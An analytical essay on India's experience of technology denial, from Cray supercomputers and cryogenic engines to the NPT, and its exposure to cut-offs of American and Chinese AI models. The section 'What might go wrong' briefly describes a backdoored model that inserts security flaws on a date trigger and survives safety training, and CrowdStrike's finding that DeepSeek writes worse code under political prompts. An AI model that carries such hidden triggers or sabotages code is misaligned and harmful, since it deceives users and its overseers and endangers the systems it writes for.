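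In the mid-1980s Washington agreed to ease technology exports to India if India guarded against their diversion. India then asked for a powerful Cray supercomputer for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore. American officials feared that scientists would use it to design weapons, and offered a less powerful model for weather forecasting, with checks on its use. India bought the smaller Cray and also set up a public laboratory, C-DAC, which finished a machine called PARAM 8000 in 1991. The popular version, in which the Americans refused to sell and India built its own, leaves out this purchase. PARAM was a real achievement, linking many cheap processors to work in parallel when that approach was still fairly new, but it relied on British processors.

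In 1991 India also ordered cryogenic rocket engines, and the know-how to make them, from the Soviet trading agency Glavkosmos. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and oxygen, which lets a rocket lift heavier satellites. The United States said the deal broke the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among suppliers to limit the spread of missiles, and put sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian space agency, ISRO. Indians replied, reasonably, that an engine which takes so long to fuel would make a poor weapon. In 1993 Russia, which wanted American cooperation in space, gave way and sold India finished engines without the technology.

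ISRO flew a rocket with a Russian cryogenic stage in 2001. Its first flight with an Indian stage failed in 2010, and a later one succeeded in January 2014. Russia had broken its word to India under American pressure. The same could happen with the Emirati supercomputer planned for India, which would use American chips, so a plan to spread India's dependence over several countries needs to allow for that risk.

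### GPS and Nayara

In the best-known but least documented case, India is said to have asked the United States for GPS data on the area of the 1999 Kargil war and been turned down. Indian soldiers were fighting to remove Pakistani forces from mountain positions in Kashmir at the time. Indian newspapers have repeated the story for years, but no public document seems to record either the request or the refusal. Anyone with a receiver could pick up the civilian GPS signal in 1999, but the United States deliberately limited its accuracy everywhere to about 100 metres until May 2000. It kept the precise signal for its own forces and some allies. If India asked for anything, it was probably the precise signal, which the United States had never promised it.

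The United States is said to have refused India GPS data during the 1999 Kargil war. Whether or not it is true, the story may well have helped to win support for NavIC, the regional navigation system that India approved in 2006. India launched the last of the original seven satellites in 2016. The early satellites carried Swiss atomic clocks, several of which broke down. By July 2025 only four satellites were providing positions, the minimum needed to calculate a location.

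Nayara Energy's case is recent and much better attested. Nayara runs a large refinery in Gujarat, and the Russian oil company Rosneft owns about 49 per cent of it. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara as part of its measures against Russia. Four days later Microsoft suspended the company's email and other services because of the sanctions, although Nayara said it had paid for them in full. Nayara went to the Delhi High Court, and Microsoft restored the services on 30 July. India doesn't recognise EU sanctions, and the American government had not ordered the suspension.

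Nayara and the June 2026 order resemble each other more than they resemble the older cases. With Tarapur, Cray and the rocket engines, the United States was trying to limit what India in particular could do, and the restrictions lasted for years. In 2025 and 2026, service was interrupted because of disputes that had nothing to do with India, and it returned within weeks. Such interruptions are less hostile but harder to prevent, because good relations with Washington don't protect India from them.

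### Does denial speed self-reliance?

Many Indians draw from this history the hopeful lesson that each refusal pushed the country to build what it had been denied. *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, by Arindam Goswami of the Takshashila Institution, makes the most careful version of this argument. It argues that technology denial works only when the suppliers control the supply chain and act together, and the target has little research capacity and no alternative source. Iraq in the 1980s fits that description. India had good scientists, so it could eventually get past even the nuclear controls, which Goswami considers about the tightest ever devised. He sees the 2008 civil nuclear agreement as the suppliers' admission of defeat.

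Goswami acknowledges that India took decades to master the nuclear fuel cycle and spent money it needed elsewhere. He still concludes that denial can leave a country stronger in the long run.

His cases show that being denied a technology can make a government start a programme, but not that the country gets the technology sooner than it would have through trade. The dates mostly suggest that it gets the technology later.

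| Technology | Refused or restricted | Indian replacement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer | 1987 | PARAM 8000, 1991 | 4 years |
| Cryogenic engine know-how | 1993 | First successful flight, 2014 | 21 years |
| Precise satellite navigation | 1999 (disputed) | Seven NavIC satellites, 2016 | 17 years |
| Enriched uranium for Tarapur | about 1980 | None; India bought from other countries | – |
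| Fighter-jet engines | 1998 | None in service | – |

Under the original contract with Glavkosmos, Indian engineers would have had the cryogenic technology in the 1990s. India became self-reliant in cryogenics because it was denied this quicker route.

Enthusiasts for denial tend to leave out the case in the last row. After India's nuclear tests in 1998, American sanctions interrupted work on the Tejas, an Indian light fighter. Indian engineers finished its flight-control software on their own. But the engine India had been developing for it since the 1980s never gave enough thrust, and the Tejas still flies on General Electric engines. India seems to have done better when it lacked software or a clever design than when it lacked special materials and years of factory experience. In this respect, advanced chips are much more like jet engines than software.

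Goswami's account of supercomputing is also weaker than the rest. He traces American restrictions to the 1998 nuclear tests and presents the National Supercomputing Mission as partly a response, but the mission began 17 years after the tests, in 2015, and India's PARAM supercomputers came before both. He puts the Indian-made content of the mission's machines at about half.

He credits India's success in space partly to partners outside the Missile Technology Control Regime, such as Russia. Russia supplied engines but gave in to American pressure to withhold the technology behind them, so its help was worth less than his framework implies.

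Goswami expects technology denial to be least effective in AI, because much of the field is software and published methods. Nobody could take back Meta's LLaMA model, for example, after it spread across the internet in 2023. His argument is persuasive for knowledge and open-weight models, but not for models that run on American-controlled servers. In June, a single letter cut off all Indian users of one such model within hours. His AI forecast is also about China, which has far more compute and many more experienced developers than India. American companies supply all of the IndiaAI Mission's chips, and Goswami ranks hardware controls as the more effective kind.

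AI also differs from the older technologies in that its frontier keeps advancing. Kapoor and Zutshi, writing in the Economic Times ten days after the order, accept that nuclear denial changed how India acquired the technology but not what it ultimately achieved. Nuclear technology, however, has thresholds, and a country that crosses one has what it wanted. A cryogenic engine that arrived 20 years late was still useful in 2014, but an AI model that late would be worthless. Even PARAM's four-year delay, the shortest in the table, would be very long for AI. Sarvam 105B trails the largest models of 2025 by about four years in compute.

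Kapoor and Zutshi therefore want India to prepare for the next cut-off with an "AI continuity doctrine". They don't think buying chips and backing one promising company will be enough, and want India to create the conditions for ten companies like Sarvam. Their model is Singapore, which built biomedical research institutes and recruited foreign scientists to run them before it had much of a biomedical industry. This approach is sensible but slow, and it would not have helped in June.

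To get through an interruption of a few weeks, India mainly needs a tested substitute already running. Older American models were enough this time, and open-weight ones would be enough under a wider ban. A cut-off lasting years would be much harder to cope with, but nothing since 1 July suggests that Washington is planning one. The chance of one is probably small in any given year, but Indian officials remember that the Tarapur agreement also looked safe when India signed it.

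Goswami thinks denial achieves more when the supplier also offers access in return for a change of policy. India's record gives American negotiators only limited reason to expect this to work. India accepted inspectors at Tarapur and checks on how it used the Cray because both were conditions on goods it was buying. But when the Americans wanted inspections of its whole nuclear programme in return for fuel, India refused and found another supplier.

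## What can China offer, and why does India take so little of it?

Only China has general-purpose AI models close to the American ones, so India would have to turn to China for a second foreign supplier of comparable models. China also claims an Indian state as its own and arms Pakistan. The Indian government has accepted little of what Beijing has offered, but Indian companies use Chinese models that anyone can download for free.

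### The border, Pakistan and the thaw

After winning the 1962 war, China kept Aksai Chin, a high desert that India considers part of Ladakh. China also claims nearly all of Arunachal Pradesh, an Indian state in the eastern Himalayas with more than a million people. The two armies face each other across the Line of Actual Control, though their governments have never agreed exactly where it runs. The border is about 3,800 kilometres long and largely undemarcated, according to AsiaOne's *China, India hold border talks, agree to continue search for boundary settlement* (2026).

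On 15 June 2020, Indian and Chinese soldiers fought with stones and clubs in the Galwan valley in Ladakh. Twenty Indians died, and China later acknowledged four deaths of its own. These were the first deaths from fighting on the border in 45 years, and they turned Indian opinion sharply against Chinese companies.

China also supplies about four-fifths of Pakistan's imported weapons. In May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir, India struck targets in Pakistan and the two countries fought for four days. Pakistan flew Chinese J-10C fighters carrying Chinese missiles. That July, a deputy chief of the Indian army said China had passed Pakistan live information about Indian deployments. Beijing said its defence ties with Pakistan were normal and not aimed at anyone. Outsiders can't easily verify the general's claim, but officers who believe it won't want Chinese software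 in their own operations.

Relations between India and China began to thaw in October 2024, when the two governments agreed on patrols at the last two contested points in Ladakh. Modi and Xi Jinping then met at that year's summit of BRICS, a group of emerging economies, and direct flights resumed a year later. Chatham House's *The India–China reset will continue at the BRICS summit* (2026) credits the meeting with starting the reset, and says that strained ties with the Trump administration gave India another reason to improve its relations with other countries.

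In August 2026 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, and India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, held their countries' 25th round of boundary talks. They reaffirmed that they would seek a "package solution" and agreed to meet again in India in 2027, according to Xinhua's *China, India hold special representatives talks on boundary question in Beijing* (2026). Xi visited New Delhi the following month, for the first time since 2019.

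Relations were less comfortable by November. Outlook India's *India, China Hold 10-Day Military Talks To Ease Tensions Along Arunachal Border* (2026) reports that senior commanders spent nearly ten days on talks to ease tensions in Arunachal Pradesh before winter. It was their second round there since September, and Hindustan Times' *India-China military commanders' talks focus on border management, outstanding issues along LAC* (2026) mentions reports of friction. Li (2026), in *China-India border situation 'remains generally stable'*, reports that on 26 November a Chinese defence ministry spokesperson called the border generally stable and, in the same answer, repeated China's claim to Arunachal Pradesh. Relations are better than in 2020, but the two governments haven't settled the dispute that caused the fighting.

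### Barriers on both sides

In April 2020, two months before the Galwan clash, India began requiring government approval for investors from any country that shares a land border with it. It feared that Chinese investors would buy Indian companies cheaply during the pandemic. In March 2026 the cabinet loosened the rule by exempting foreign funds with small, non-controlling Chinese stakes and promising decisions within 60 days on investments in some kinds of electronics manufacturing.

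After Galwan the government banned TikTok, WeChat and 57 other Chinese apps, and by the end of 2020 it had blocked more than 250. Since June 2021 telecom companies have had to buy new equipment from "trusted sources". This has kept Huawei and ZTE out of India's 5G networks, although the government never banned either by name. The military is stricter, and in February 2025 the defence ministry cancelled orders for 400 army drones because they contained Chinese parts.

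India has no nationwide ban on DeepSeek. In January 2025 the finance ministry told its staff to keep AI tools off office devices, naming both ChatGPT and DeepSeek, because they could expose confidential documents.

India still imported about $113 billion worth of Chinese goods in the financial year 2024–25, roughly eight times what it sold to China. Indian officials worry most about who owns a company, who can read its data and who can access a network, and a Chinese circuit board in a washing machine raises none of these problems.

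China has its own restrictions. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for several rare-earth metals and the magnets made from them, which are used in electric motors. Indian carmakers ran short within weeks. That summer Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones, called more than 300 Chinese engineers home from its Indian factories. Press reports linked this to informal pressure from Beijing, which had also slowed exports of factory machinery to India. Indian officials said in August 2025 that Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, had promised to deal with their shortages of rare earths, fertiliser and tunnelling machines.

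Xavier cites China's rare-earth restrictions and Trump's tariffs as the two cases in which India has felt others use trade as a weapon. The restrictions affect AI indirectly, but the effect could be large. A humanoid robot may contain dozens of motors that need rare-earth magnets, so a country that can't get the magnets can't build many robots. Beijing and Washington have given India about equal reason to distrust them as suppliers.

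### Seats, clouds and factories

Xi made his most detailed offer at the BRICS summit in New Delhi on 13 September 2026. According to People's Daily's *Full text of Chinese President Xi Jinping's speech at Session II* (2026), he said China would take the lead in an open-source AI community for BRICS, support cooperation in "developing and applying large language models", and run seminars and training courses. He also proposed a shared cloud platform, help with building smart factories, and an alliance to train engineers and recognise each other's qualifications. Hindustan Times' *China will lead creation of open source AI for Brics* (2026) reports that he had proposed a separate initiative on using AI in industry the day before.

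Xi gave no budget for this and named no models. He also asked for little in return. The speech doesn't require members to avoid American suppliers or refrain from training their own models, and his offer, taken at face value, would help them build more.

China can offer very little compute. American export controls have left it short of advanced AI chips, and its own companies want every one they can get. Using Huawei's chips would also carry the legal risk that Washington warned of in 2025.

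India had not yet answered Xi's open-source offer on the day he made it, as Jagran's *BRICS को AI का ओपन सोर्स देगा चीन* (2026) reported, and it does not seem to have publicly accepted since. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches open-source AI to BRICS as Beijing weighs curbs*, argues that the pitch failed to win over the other BRICS members because their joint declaration doesn't mention it. But the leaders adopted that declaration on 12 September, a day before Xi described the open-source community, so the omission is poor evidence of what they thought of the idea.

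The declaration's silence on the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Xi invited BRICS members to join the same day, is more significant. WAICO is a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body that works on standards, safety and technology sharing. Twenty-nine countries, including Pakistan and Russia, signed its founding agreement on 16 July, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). India was the only one of the five countries that made up BRICS before its recent expansion that did not sign.

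Indian officials had hinted at this a year earlier. Outlook Business' *India Signals Cautious Backing for China's Global AI Body* describes them as willing to discuss AI governance with Beijing and perhaps to welcome the organisation in a joint statement, without joining it. The Week's *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an opinion piece by a fellow at an Indian think tank, suggests that India had security concerns and was uncomfortable with a body meant as an alternative to Western rules. This is a guess, but it is consistent with India's decision to join Pax Silica five months before. The article also warns that India may lose influence by staying away, particularly when Washington keeps changing its policy.

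That warning seems overdone for now. WAICO is new and has not yet written any rule that India would have wanted to influence. A seat would also have done little for India's status, since China founded and hosts the organisation and had already recruited 28 other members. India had already held its own global AI summit in February, and Hindustan Times' *Xi's open-source AI pitch* (2026) describes India's position there as a third way between Washington and Beijing.

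India used its BRICS chairmanship to pursue this third way. In May, the group's foreign ministers called for cooperation to make AI resources more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. In August, members committed to joint research on emerging technologies in a declaration called the Chennai Consensus. Chatham House says New Delhi has played down ideas such as replacing the dollar, and wants BRICS to be non-Western without being anti-Western. A Chinese-led AI bloc would be hard to present that way. But China chairs BRICS in 2027, so Xi can bring his proposals back with more control over the agenda.

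Indian commentators were less dismissive than their government's silence might suggest. *China, India share objective interests in AI co-op* (Deng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, surveys the Indian press. The Indian Express saw a possible alternative to closed American systems, while the Times of India worried about security and dependence. Sagar Vishnoi, who runs an Indian AI organisation, had warned before the summit that swapping Western cloud providers for others wouldn't make anyone sovereign. Surprisingly for a state newspaper, the article also quotes Hu Zhiyong, a Chinese specialist on India, who doubts that the two countries will turn potential into actual projects while they trust each other so little.

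India will probably find cheap Chinese robots harder to resist. In 2025 the Chinese company Unitree began selling a small humanoid for about $6,000, far below Western makers' prices. Sharma fears that India will either need Chinese robots it doesn't want to buy or pay much more for Western ones. He would accept an Indian robot with a few Chinese magnets. India restricts Chinese drones but has no comparable rule for robots in private factories.

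### Why a downloaded model is different

Chinese developers turned to open-weight models partly because of American pressure. *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, begins its account in late 2022, when Washington restricted chip sales to China a month before ChatGPT appeared. Chinese laboratories hurried to catch up, and open-weight models soon became central to their effort. The developers hope that free models will win them users who later pay for cloud services and support, according to BOFIT (2026), a research institute at Finland's central bank. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, describes China as fully committed to open source.

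Once someone in India has downloaded such a model, its developer can't see what users type into it and Beijing can't recall it. Downloading it also requires no agreement between the two governments, which spares India the embarrassment of accepting help from China.

Running one is also fairly cheap. A model with N parameters stored at one byte each needs about N bytes of memory. DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters, or 671 gigabytes, and an H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes. Sixteen H100s hold 1,280 gigabytes, enough for the model and for the text it is working on. At the IndiaAI Mission's price of about ₹140 an hour for each chip, a copy running all year would cost

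16 × ₹140 × 8,760 hours ≈ ₹2 crore,

or less than $250,000. A ministry with many users would need several copies, but even a hundred would take only 1,600 of the mission's 38,000 chips.

In one week of January 2025, India's finance ministry told its staff to avoid DeepSeek, and the electronics minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers. The two positions are compatible. The ministry was worried about an app that sends whatever people type to a company abroad, and a copy of the model on an Indian server sends no data out unless its operator allows it.

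*Let's make China work for us, securely*, an Indian opinion piece from July 2026, goes further and argues that the cheaper Chinese option may be the more sovereign one, despite the hostility between the two countries. When a bank builds a service on ChatGPT or Claude, a company under American jurisdiction processes every query, but if the bank runs an open-weight model on its own hardware, it processes the queries itself. The argument is right about models India already has, but not about future ones.

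### How much do Indians use them?

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of how many Indian companies run Chinese models. Open-weight models are hard to count because users can run them without telling anyone. The best Indian figure covers only downloads of DeepSeek's app. The tracking firm Appfigures estimated that Indians made about 16 per cent of the app's first 16 million downloads in January 2025, or around 2.5 million, more than users in any other country. That shows curiosity about a free product, and many of those people probably stopped using it.

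Some Indian companies do offer Chinese models. Krutrim, an AI company founded by the head of the taxi firm Ola, offered DeepSeek's models from Indian servers within weeks of R1's release. Sarvam included DeepSeek's models in its new service for open-weight models and told critics that its motto hadn't changed, according to Constantin (2026), in *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*. Bordoloi (2026), in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models*, is not alarmed by Sarvam's decision and considers India's position in AI better than most people think.

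American companies show more clearly what such use can look like, because two committees of the US House of Representatives made three of them answer questions. Constantin reports that Airbnb runs a customised version of Alibaba's Qwen on American servers to help with about 80,000 conversations a day between guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash uses 25 families of Chinese models. It said it could replace most of them almost immediately, but might need six months to replace one that is built into a larger system. An Indian bank might also need that long, though no foreign government could force it to switch faster.

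### What might go wrong

A model can still give bad answers when it runs offline and can't send secrets to Beijing. In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the behaviour. A hostile developer could do the same with a trigger that outsiders wouldn't think to test.

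The security firm CrowdStrike found serious flaws in 19 per cent of answers when it asked DeepSeek's R1 for code without mentioning politics, and in about 27 per cent when it said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of the model's political training than a deliberate trap. Either way, an Indian engineer would have trouble finding every phrase that makes the code worse, and many Indian place names are politically sensitive in China.

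This is a strong reason to keep Chinese models away from weapons and power grids, but a much weaker one to keep them out of a shop's customer service, where the worst outcome is usually a bad reply. Indian officials could sensibly set rules by type of use and require people to review any code that a Chinese model writes for the government.

Censorship is easier to notice and partly fixable. In early 2025 DeepSeek's app refused to answer Indian journalists' questions about Arunachal Pradesh. Some of the filtering is in the app and disappears when someone runs the model without it, but some is in the model's parameters. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek's R1 model to answer questions that China censors, and Indian developers could do the same. They would have to repeat the work for each new model, and they might miss subtler slants in how the model describes the border.

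The supply of new models is a bigger worry. *Let's make China work for us, securely* puts the best Chinese open-weight models about eight months behind the American frontier. Part of their progress may depend on American models. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC state centric AI governance weakens protection of rights* recounts Anthropic's February 2026 accusation that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax used fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers in bulk and train on them. If the accusation is true and American companies find a way to stop this, the gap could widen.

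Beijing might also stop the releases itself. China's commerce ministry has been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models with Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai, partly because of concern about American models such as Mythos, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). The limits would cover both open-weight and closed models, including some that developers haven't released yet, according to The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models*. TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) reports that Beijing is also considering limits on training data and chip designs.

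Over the summer, Chinese officials were still discussing limits on AI exports. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* found no published rule, and the options ranged from simple registration to keeping the most capable future models inside China. The article says Chinese open-weight models probably won't vanish, but that it is no longer safe to assume every new one will be available. Xi offered BRICS an open-source community while his officials were considering these limits. He may intend to do both, by sharing good models abroad while keeping the most capable ones in China.

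After a ban, India would keep all the models it had already downloaded. They would remain useful for translation or routine programming for years, but would quickly fall behind in cybersecurity, where defenders have to keep up with whatever attackers are using.

### Could Beijing buy Indian restraint?

Beijing has shown no sign of wanting India to promise not to train frontier models. If it did want that promise, it could offer valuable things in return, including a border settlement and an end to arms sales to Pakistan, neither of which the United States can provide. But India would have to give up a technology with military uses in exchange for promises from China, the country it is most likely to need that technology against. Many Indians believe China broke earlier border agreements in 2020, and China's defence ministry repeated its claim to Arunachal Pradesh less than three months after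 Xi's visit. No Indian government could win domestic support for that bargain. India would probably also lose its place in Pax Silica, and with it easy access to American chips.

China's models have more effect on what Washington could buy. In the earlier insurance formula, V was the yearly value of foreign access, p the yearly chance of losing it and s the share that a downloaded model would preserve. By the same reasoning, an American guarantee of access is worth

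p × (1 − s) × V

a year. Suppose that p is 10 per cent. If Chinese models preserve 80 per cent of the value, the guarantee is worth 2 per cent of V. If China stops publishing and s falls to 40 per cent, it is worth 6 per cent. (Both figures for s are guesses.) Setting p to 1 gives the cost of an American threat to cut India off for good, which comes to 20 per cent of V in the first case and 60 per cent in the second. So the commerce ministry in Beijing could triple the value of an American promise to India without anyone in Washington doing anything.

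The share s also differs by task. India's persistence in seeking access to Mythos suggests that officials thought downloadable Chinese models were no substitute in cybersecurity, so an American offer of access would matter most in that field.

Washington could also try to make the Chinese alternative harder to use. Constantin reports that the maker of Cursor, an American coding tool built on a Chinese model, told the House committees it would explore dropping such models because of "geopolitical risk". Indian IT companies earn much of their money from American clients, who could demand that they drop Chinese models too. If the San Francisco Declaration's members put Chinese models on their list of concerns, the Indian government might face the same demand. It could agree not to use the models in sensitive systems, as it has with Huawei's equipment, and the files would still be on Indian disks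 if India lost access to American AI.

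## Why did India refuse the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty?

In the late 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union wanted India to sign the NPT, which would have meant promising never to make nuclear weapons. India wanted to know who would then protect it from China, which had recently built its own. It sought a security guarantee for more than three years, was offered a weak one, and never signed the treaty. This is the closest precedent for asking India to forgo frontier AI in exchange for protection.

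### The date that left India out

The treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which covers the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. These five may keep their weapons, but they promise not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline. All other members promise never to make or acquire nuclear weapons and to let international inspectors check their nuclear plants. In return they can share in civilian nuclear technology, but the treaty does not commit anyone to defend them.

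China tested a bomb 26 months before the treaty's cutoff date for nuclear-weapon states. India might have qualified too if Homi Bhabha, its chief atomic scientist, had been right about how soon he could build one. Weiss's *India and the NPT* describes a 1960 meeting at which Bhabha told Nehru that a bomb would take about a year. In February 1965 he told the American official George Ball that he needed 18 months, according to Frontline's *The nuclear guarantee episode* (2001). That would have meant a test in August 1966. Bhabha was almost certainly too optimistic, since India was producing only small quantities of plutonium in 1968. Nobody in Delhi in 1965 could have known which cutoff date the negotiators would choose.

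The outcome especially galled India because it had helped to start the negotiations. *Debating the Nuclear Legacy of India* (Joshi 2017) explains that Indian officials first saw the treaty as a way to halt China's weapons programme. Instead, the final text recognised China as a nuclear-weapon state and would have required India to forgo nuclear weapons.

### After the Chinese test

China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October 1964, two years after defeating India in the border war. President Lyndon Johnson soon declared that countries that did not seek nuclear weapons could count on strong American support against nuclear blackmail. Lal Bahadur Shastri, who had become prime minister when Nehru died that May, decided to rely on foreign guarantees instead of building a bomb. *Shastri gets his way on nuclear policy* (Indian Express, 2012) calls the idea "half-baked", because it was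 far from clear how he would get such guarantees. Shastri may also have been hedging. In December the American embassy heard in confidence that the cabinet had told Bhabha to start the first stages of work on a bomb.

The simplest guarantee would have been an American one. A month before the test, the American ambassador, Chester Bowles, had suggested "a quiet understanding" that would cover India much as the American nuclear umbrella covered Japan. But in early November, India's ambassador in Washington said that non-alignment ruled out a firm defence agreement. The Pentagon was not keen on one either. The notes to Foster's *Memorandum of Conversation*, an American record from that month, show that the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff favoured general assurances to all non-nuclear states. The Joint Chiefs also opposed a joint guarantee with the Soviet Union,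 the only kind a non-aligned country could comfortably accept.

In February 1965 the American secretary of state, Dean Rusk, instructed an envoy to tell India that the United States would not "stand by and watch India be threatened with nuclear destruction". As evidence he cited the 1962 war, when an American carrier was on its way to the Bay of Bengal as the fighting ended. But Rusk did not propose a treaty, and in July 1966 he advised President Johnson to take "no dramatic steps" to keep India from starting a weapons programme, and Johnson agreed.

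### L. K. Jha's mission

Indira Gandhi, Nehru's daughter, became prime minister in January 1966. In 1967 she sent her secretary, L. K. Jha, to find out what the nuclear powers would put in writing. He went to Moscow in February, then returned there in April and also visited Paris, Washington and London. The best account of what he heard is his top-secret report of 2 May, Jha (1967), *Telegram from L.K. Jha, 'Nuclear Security'*.

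The Soviet Union made the strongest offer but also asked for the most in return. After India complained about their draft declaration, Soviet officials revised it so that help could begin while a threat was still developing, without waiting for the UN Security Council. But they wrote that the Council's nuclear members "will have to act immediately", which is weaker than saying that the Soviet Union will act. They also added a mention of the NPT and pressed India hard to sign the treaty. Jha doubted that they would stay so helpful if India refused.

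In Washington, Jha presented India's terms. The guarantee had to cover blackmail as well as attack, and had to come from at least the United States and the Soviet Union. After an attack, help had to come immediately under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which allows collective self-defence, and the Security Council could discuss it afterwards. The guarantors also had to act regardless of who was right in the underlying dispute. This condition mattered to India because its borders were contested, but it meant that Washington and Moscow would have to risk nuclear war over a dispute they might think India had started.

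Rusk worried mainly that a new treaty commitment would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so he wanted something the government could do under its existing powers. McNamara was inclined to like Jha's suggestion that the nuclear powers make declarations and the UN General Assembly endorse them. Nobody in Washington, London or Paris pressed Jha about signing the NPT. The French believed that both superpowers would respond to a Chinese nuclear attack on India "guarantee or no guarantee", and Jha thought so too.

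Jha also gave the Americans his own draft, in which the United States would promise to "counter and nullify" a nuclear threat. Moscow rejected it without saying exactly why. In a later Frontline article, the lawyer and historian A. G. Noorani wonders whether India was serious or only wanted to embarrass the great powers, and says that it never offered a text. Jha's report shows that he did offer one, though he called it personal.

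Jha's report also explains why the search was likely to fail. He wrote that the powers would act strongly if they had only to deal with a Chinese attack on India in the near future, but that a commitment to help any country at any time would have to be much weaker. India was asking for the broader commitment. Haksar (1967), in *Draft Reply to Starred Question No. 341 on L.K. Jha*, a briefing for Parliament by one of Indira Gandhi's closest advisers, insists that the aim was not "an assurance which would apply to India alone". A guarantee for India alone would have looked like an alliance, so India could get a strong promise only by compromising its non-alignment.

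Members of Parliament were already suspicious. In June, one asked whether Jha had tentatively accepted American and Soviet nuclear missiles on Indian soil to make the guarantee credible. The foreign minister said no, according to the Indian Parliament's *Oral Answers* (1967).

By September, neither India nor the United States was still pushing for a joint guarantee. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Americans had convinced India's deputy prime minister, Morarji Desai, that one was impractical. But according to the American record cited in Frontline, Desai himself told Rusk that such assurances would do little good.

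### What the Security Council offered

On 17 June 1968 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain made identical declarations at the UN. Two days later the Security Council passed *Resolution 255 (1968)*, which "welcomes the intention expressed by certain States" to help a country that suffers nuclear attack or is threatened with one. Ten members voted for it and none against. India abstained, along with Algeria, Brazil, France and Pakistan.

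The three powers offered much less than the terms Jha had handed over in Washington. They stated their intentions but took on no duty beyond the UN Charter. They would act through the Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action. Taiwan's government held China's seat until 1971, when Beijing took it over and could then veto any measure against itself. The offer also covered only members of the NPT. India objected that the Charter protects every UN member, regardless of which other treaties it has signed.

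Canada made the best case for the resolution, in the UN Security Council's *Fourteen Hundred and Thirty-First Meeting* (1968). Its delegate noted that a firmer text was not achievable, because nuclear powers didn't want new treaty obligations and strictly non-aligned states didn't want ties resembling an alliance. He thought it still meant something for Washington, Moscow and London to declare a common intent in public. Paraguay's delegate said that limited guarantees were better than none. That was reasonable for Paraguay, which felt far removed from any likely aggressor, but India had a nuclear-armed neighbour that had invaded it six years earlier, and signing the treaty would have meant giving up the option of a bomb.

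India had more or less decided against signing by late 1967, when Canada's high commissioner in Delhi warned Indira Gandhi that refusal would have economic repercussions. According to American cables described in *On eve of NPT, U.S. knew India would go nuclear* (Varadarajan, 2008), she replied that with China at her back and Pakistan nearby she had to keep the nuclear option open. The foreign secretary, Rajeshwar Dayal, reportedly told the same diplomat that India would not give up "an iota of hard-fought independence" and that others could stop their aid if they liked. Both remarks reached the Americans second-hand, so the wording may not be exact. India was then short of food and living partly on American grain, so Dayal's answer carried real risk.

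In April 1968 Vikram Sarabhai, who ran the atomic programme after Bhabha's death in 1966, gave an American official four conditions for considering signature. The nuclear powers would have to freeze their arsenals, and India would need stronger security guarantees. Inspections would have to apply to every signatory, and either all countries or none would be free to make nuclear explosives for peaceful uses such as digging canals. No nuclear power was going to accept these conditions. Bowles had hoped that flattering Sarabhai with a visit to Geneva and Washington might soften him, but it evidently didn't.

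India refused the treaty quietly, abstaining on 12 June when 95 countries in the General Assembly voted to commend it. Haksar had told India's UN delegation that April to avoid polemics and not to lead any attempt at delay. Yogesh Joshi explains that India wanted the superpowers on good terms with each other because that isolated China, and a fight over the treaty would have annoyed both of them.

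### Moscow's treaty and the two sets of tests

India eventually got something like a guarantee without having to sign the NPT, but only from Moscow. The Soviet Union proposed a friendship treaty in 1969, after its troops clashed with Chinese troops on the Ussuri river. India accepted in August 1971, as war with Pakistan approached. The promise of help was loose, but Yogesh Joshi believes the treaty deterred both China and the United States from actively helping Pakistan in the war that December. The treaty supports Jha's prediction that powers promise more when the danger is specific.

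During India's 1971 war with Pakistan, the US Navy sent the carrier Enterprise into the Bay of Bengal to put pressure on India, although it had sent a carrier toward the same waters to help India in 1962.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. The device was not a usable weapon, and India had no programme to turn it into one. India began to assemble a hidden arsenal only in the late 1980s.

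In May 1998 India announced that it had exploded five more devices, including a hydrogen bomb, and Pakistan announced six tests two weeks later, as Paul recounts in *The Systemic Bases of India's Challenge to the Global Nuclear Order*. The NPT partly explains the timing. Its members had extended it indefinitely in 1995, and a treaty banning all nuclear tests seemed to be on the way. *Lessons from India's Nuclear Tests* argues that Indian scientists expected the diplomatic and economic consequences of testing to keep getting worse. The pressure on India not to test probably led it to test sooner.

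### Competing explanations

Jha wrote in March 1967 that the main argument for an Indian bomb was the Chinese threat. *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'*, published in The National Interest in 2016, attributes to Haksar a note from about 1968 that called for missiles that could reach China's industrial heartland and for nuclear-powered submarines to carry more missiles. If Haksar wrote that, India refused the treaty because it had already chosen to build a large arsenal.

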